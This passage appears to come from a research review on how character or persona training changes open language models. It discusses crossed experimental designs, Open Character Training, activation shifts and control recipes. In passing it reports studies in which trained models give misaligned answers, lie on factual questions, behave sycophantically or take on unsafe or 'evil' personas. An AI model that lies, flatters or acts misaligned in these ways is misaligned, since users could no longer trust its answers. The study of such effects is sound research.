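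Zhou and colleagues also asked whether training changes persona effects in the same way in different models. For each attribute and type of question, they fitted a gain, the number by which training multiplies the effect. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of question. Using separate gains instead of one shared multiplier improved OLMo-3's Q² on new questions by 0.031. Using gains from the other six pairs, rescaled to fit OLMo-3, lowered it by 0.018 on average. Across all 42 transfers between pairs, gains from another pair did worse than one shared multiplier in 40, and significantly worse in 29. Zhou and colleagues conclude that persona effects are predictable but do not transfer between models.

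The gains can still look almost identical. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts within a model pair, the correlation between the old and new gains was 0.97 to 0.99 without subtracting the mean, but 0.15 to 0.63 after subtracting it. Most of the apparent agreement came from an average that all the gains shared. A common role-play component can similarly make unrelated persona vectors look alike.

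These results come from the probabilities of single-letter answers, and the attributes describe people the model imitates. The results may not hold for longer responses or for traits of the assistant itself, such as sycophancy.

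## Separating the effect of the training recipe from that of the base model

If a Qwen assistant and a Llama assistant arrange their traits differently, the cause could be their developers' post-training, the pretraining data, the architecture or the tokeniser, since all of these differ between the two models. No measure of similarity between the finished assistants can separate these causes. Following one model through its post-training stages, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with OLMo-3, shows what one recipe did to one base model, but not whether another recipe would have done the same or whether the same recipe would change another base model in the same way.

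### The crossed design

Separating the effect of the training recipe from that of the base model requires a crossed design, which applies several recipes to each of several base models and repeats every combination with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights. For example, two base models, two recipes and three seeds require 12 training runs.

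| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same base, same recipe | Seed | How much results vary by chance |
| Same base, different recipes | Recipe and seed | The recipe's effect, if it exceeds the variation between seeds |
| Different bases, same recipe | Base and seed | The base's effect, if it exceeds the variation between seeds |
| Qwen assistant and Llama assistant | Everything | No single cause |

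For a score that means the same thing in every model, such as a judge's rating of sycophancy, the design splits each result into parts:

score = overall mean + base effect + recipe effect + interaction + seed noise

The interaction is the extent to which a training recipe's effect depends on the base model. One run per combination of recipe and base model is not enough to distinguish the interaction from seed noise.

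Seed noise can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tune five times. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. A gap of that size between single runs of two recipes would not be evidence that the recipes differ. Additional seeds can also support a null result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) repeated a null result with a second training seed and measured a drift of −2.3 points, again within its margin of 5.

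Such replications rarely include comparisons of activations. Nadaf used three seeds for the fine-tunes that gave 27.7% misaligned answers, but the 0.90 similarity is between misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets, so it doesn't measure seed noise.

### A crossed experiment on behaviour

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran the full design on cognitive biases, such as the framing effect. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds each, and scored every model on 32 biases. They then tested whether the scores grouped better by pretrained model or by dataset. They used three standard measures of grouping, including the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely.

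| Models grouped by | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 |
| Random labels | 0.014 |

Pretraining mattered more than the instruction data, and the same was true of Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, and the design counts any effect of architecture as an effect of pretraining. Neither dataset was designed to change these biases, and training that targets a particular character could easily have a larger effect than general instruction data.

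### Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, provide most of what a crossed study of personas would need. They wrote eleven constitutions, each a list of about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as sarcastic, sycophantic, loving or misaligned. They trained each character into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in two stages:

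1. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training, called the student, answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the student to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
2. **Introspection.** The student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a letter to an earlier version of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on this text follows.

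Both stages use LoRA. The public release includes the training data, the code, and one merged set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, for each of the 33 combinations.

The set has three limitations as a crossed design. First, all three models had already gone through their developers' instruction tuning, so "base" here means everything that happened before character training. A study of post-training as a whole would have to start from the pretrained models. Second, the training text differs between models because each student writes its own rejected answers and introspections, although the constitution and the procedure stay the same. Third, there is only one adapter per combination, so estimating seed noise would require repeating at least some of the runs.

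The published tests measure behaviour. In one of them, the original model writes the first answer in a conversation and the trained model has to continue in character. A classifier then guesses the character from the second answer. Its F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes, gives a small table of recipes against bases:

| Recipe | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
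| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection raises the score by 0.11 to 0.20 for every model, so the recipe probably has an effect, even though the training runs weren't repeated with different seeds. The differences between models are harder to interpret, because Maiya and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, and Qwen's classifier may be worse than the others.

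They also had each model choose between pairs of about 150 traits and ranked the traits by how often it chose them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. This suggests that the recipe can override much of the difference between the starting models. But part of the rise may be statistical, because training made the models' preferences much stronger, and noise disturbs a ranking less when preferences are strong.

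### Recipes that work on some models only

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, found what looks like a strong interaction between the training recipe and the base model. They wrote twelve versions of a constitution for a risk-averse agent and trained them into two Qwen and two Gemma models. All four models followed the constitution about equally well when it was in the system prompt. After training, with the constitution no longer in the prompt, the Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions on the main benchmark, while the Qwen models improved much less.

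The result depends on when training stops and how the models are tested. Qwen improved early and then levelled off, whereas Gemma barely changed for the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so a shorter run would have made Gemma look harder to train. With a different question format, the best Qwen students beat their own prompted versions.

A recipe includes a training algorithm and a choice of layers to train, as well as a constitution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on synthetic documents, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning based on a constitution. The model's rate of lying on a set of factual questions fell after the first two stages but returned almost to its original level after the third. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained two personas into five models and found that the unsafe persona generalised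 less when the training changed deeper layers. A crossed study therefore has to keep the algorithm and the trained layers the same to isolate the effect of the constitution.

### The shift in activations

The effect of a recipe inside a model can be measured as the average change in activations on identical texts:

s = (1/n) Σ (h′(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))

Here h(xᵢ) is the starting model's activation on text i, averaged over its tokens, and h′(xᵢ) is the trained model's. Both models read the same text, so s cannot come from differences in what they write. It includes the uniform shift that cancels out of a persona vector.

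It is important to compare the shifts rather than the activations themselves. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports cosines above 0.90 between the activations of a Llama model prompted to have a personality and those of one fine-tuned to have it. As with the role vectors discussed earlier, a large component common to all activations could produce cosines this high even if prompting and fine-tuning had completely different effects.

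A shift can also reflect the topic of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) computed shifts for 33 fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of unrelated texts. Steering with a shift produced text resembling the model's training data. For example, when the shift came from a model trained on risky financial advice, the response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist mentioned high-growth stocks. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed the effect. Character training uses more varied prompts, but some of them are specific to the constitution, so the "mathematical" shift may partly encode the subject of mathematics.

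Projecting the shift onto a persona vector is one way to focus on the trait. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-14B and found that training on an evil character's answers moved the model much further along its "evil" vector than training on incorrect advice did.

There is very little evidence from model internals about the effect of training on a constitution. In *ATLAS*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured activations in Gemma 3 1B with and without a constitution-trained adapter. They report a related structure in Phi-4 Mini and even in recordings from mouse brains. But they only put the constitution in Phi's prompt and didn't train Phi on it, so the study can't show whether the same training changes two models in the same way.

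### A worked example

Suppose researchers train three constitutions into Llama and Qwen with two seeds each and compute every shift. They can compare the shifts by cosine within each model, but only by their arrangement across models, as in RSA. All the numbers below are invented:

| Cosine within one model | Recipe dominates: Llama / Qwen | Base dominates: Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same constitution, two seeds | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
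| Loving and poetic | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.85 / 0.70 |
| Loving and sarcastic | −0.20 / −0.15 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Poetic and sarcastic | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
| Average shift and politeness vector | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.00 |
| Average shift and humour vector | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.55 |

In the first outcome, changing the constitution changes the shift far more than changing the seed does, and the three cosines between the constitutions' shifts follow nearly the same pattern in both models (correlation 0.98). In the second outcome, each model's shift has much the same direction whatever the constitution, and the remaining differences between constitutions don't match across models (correlation −0.50).

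Three cosines are too few for a real test. The eleven constitutions of Open Character Training would give 55 per model, enough for the relabelling test described earlier.

The last two rows matter because the training procedure itself, such as writing thousands of reflections, might push every model in the same direction, which would also explain the high cosines in the second outcome. Each model's own persona vectors help to distinguish the two explanations. Here Llama becomes more polite and Qwen more humorous, which suggests that the base model is the cause. If both had moved towards politeness by 0.50, the procedure would be the more likely cause.

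Runs of one constitution that differ only in seed give the noise ceiling for these comparisons. A cosine of 0.85 between two constitutions is almost as high as the 0.90 between two runs of one constitution, and dividing the first by the second gives about 0.94. If two runs agreed only at 0.45, a cosine of 0.40 between constitutions would mean they had almost the same effect. Different constitutions should also use different seeds, since a shared initialisation could make their shifts look more alike.

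### A control for the training itself

Fine-tuning also changes character traits it does not target. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits drifted. Much of the drift was the same whichever trait was the target. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shared drift pointed back towards the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits, as if almost any fine-tuning undid part of the developer's post-training.

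A crossed study therefore needs a control recipe that leaves the character unchanged, which is hard to achieve. An exploratory forum study trained Llama using a modified version of Open Character Training, with a constitution that contained instructions not to vary on any Big Five trait. This control changed how often the model wrongly apologised after a user's objection almost as much as training for agreeableness did. Subtracting the control's shift from the other shifts would remove the part due to the procedure. The control should also be run with several seeds, because noise from a single control run would enter every corrected shift and make them all look similar.

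### System prompts and steering as substitutes

Prompting and steering are less expensive than training dozens of models, but the evidence suggests that the three are different interventions. Maiya and colleagues found that a judge preferred the trained models' responses for coherence over those of steered models in 78% to 94% of comparisons, and over those of prompted models in 57% to 93%. Part of the advantage over steering may reflect how well they tuned the steering strengths, which they set by hand at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. Li and colleagues found that the same persona could be safe or dangerous depending on whether they prompted the model or steered it.

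*Side Effects of Character Training* compared the eleven released Qwen adapters with the same constitutions used as system prompts. Training on sarcasm raised the model's misalignment score by 140 points, more than the 115 from training on misalignment itself. Prompting for sarcasm had no such effect. Because the comparison used one base model and one adapter per constitution, the link between sarcasm and misalignment could come from the constitution, from Qwen or from that particular training run. Testing whether it is specific to Qwen requires no new training, since the Llama and Gemma adapters are public.

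The same study combined three adapters with three system prompts and attributed 78.5% of the variation in scores to the adapter and 21.5% to the prompt. These shares add up to 100%, so they leave out any interaction between adapter and prompt.

### Models with closed weights

Outside researchers cannot run these comparisons on Claude, GPT or Gemini because they have no access to the activations or the base models. They have to rely on open models or on what the developers publish, and the developers often study open models too, as Anthropic did for persona vectors and the assistant axis. OpenAI did study its own GPT-4o, but nobody outside the company can repeat that work.

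Lambert calls character training largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Results from small open models may also carry over poorly to larger ones. A commenter on the forum post *a list of research directions in character training* doubts that findings about constitutions in a 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning would hold for a frontier model. The commenter proposes finding a clear result in a large model first, then checking whether smaller ones reproduce it.
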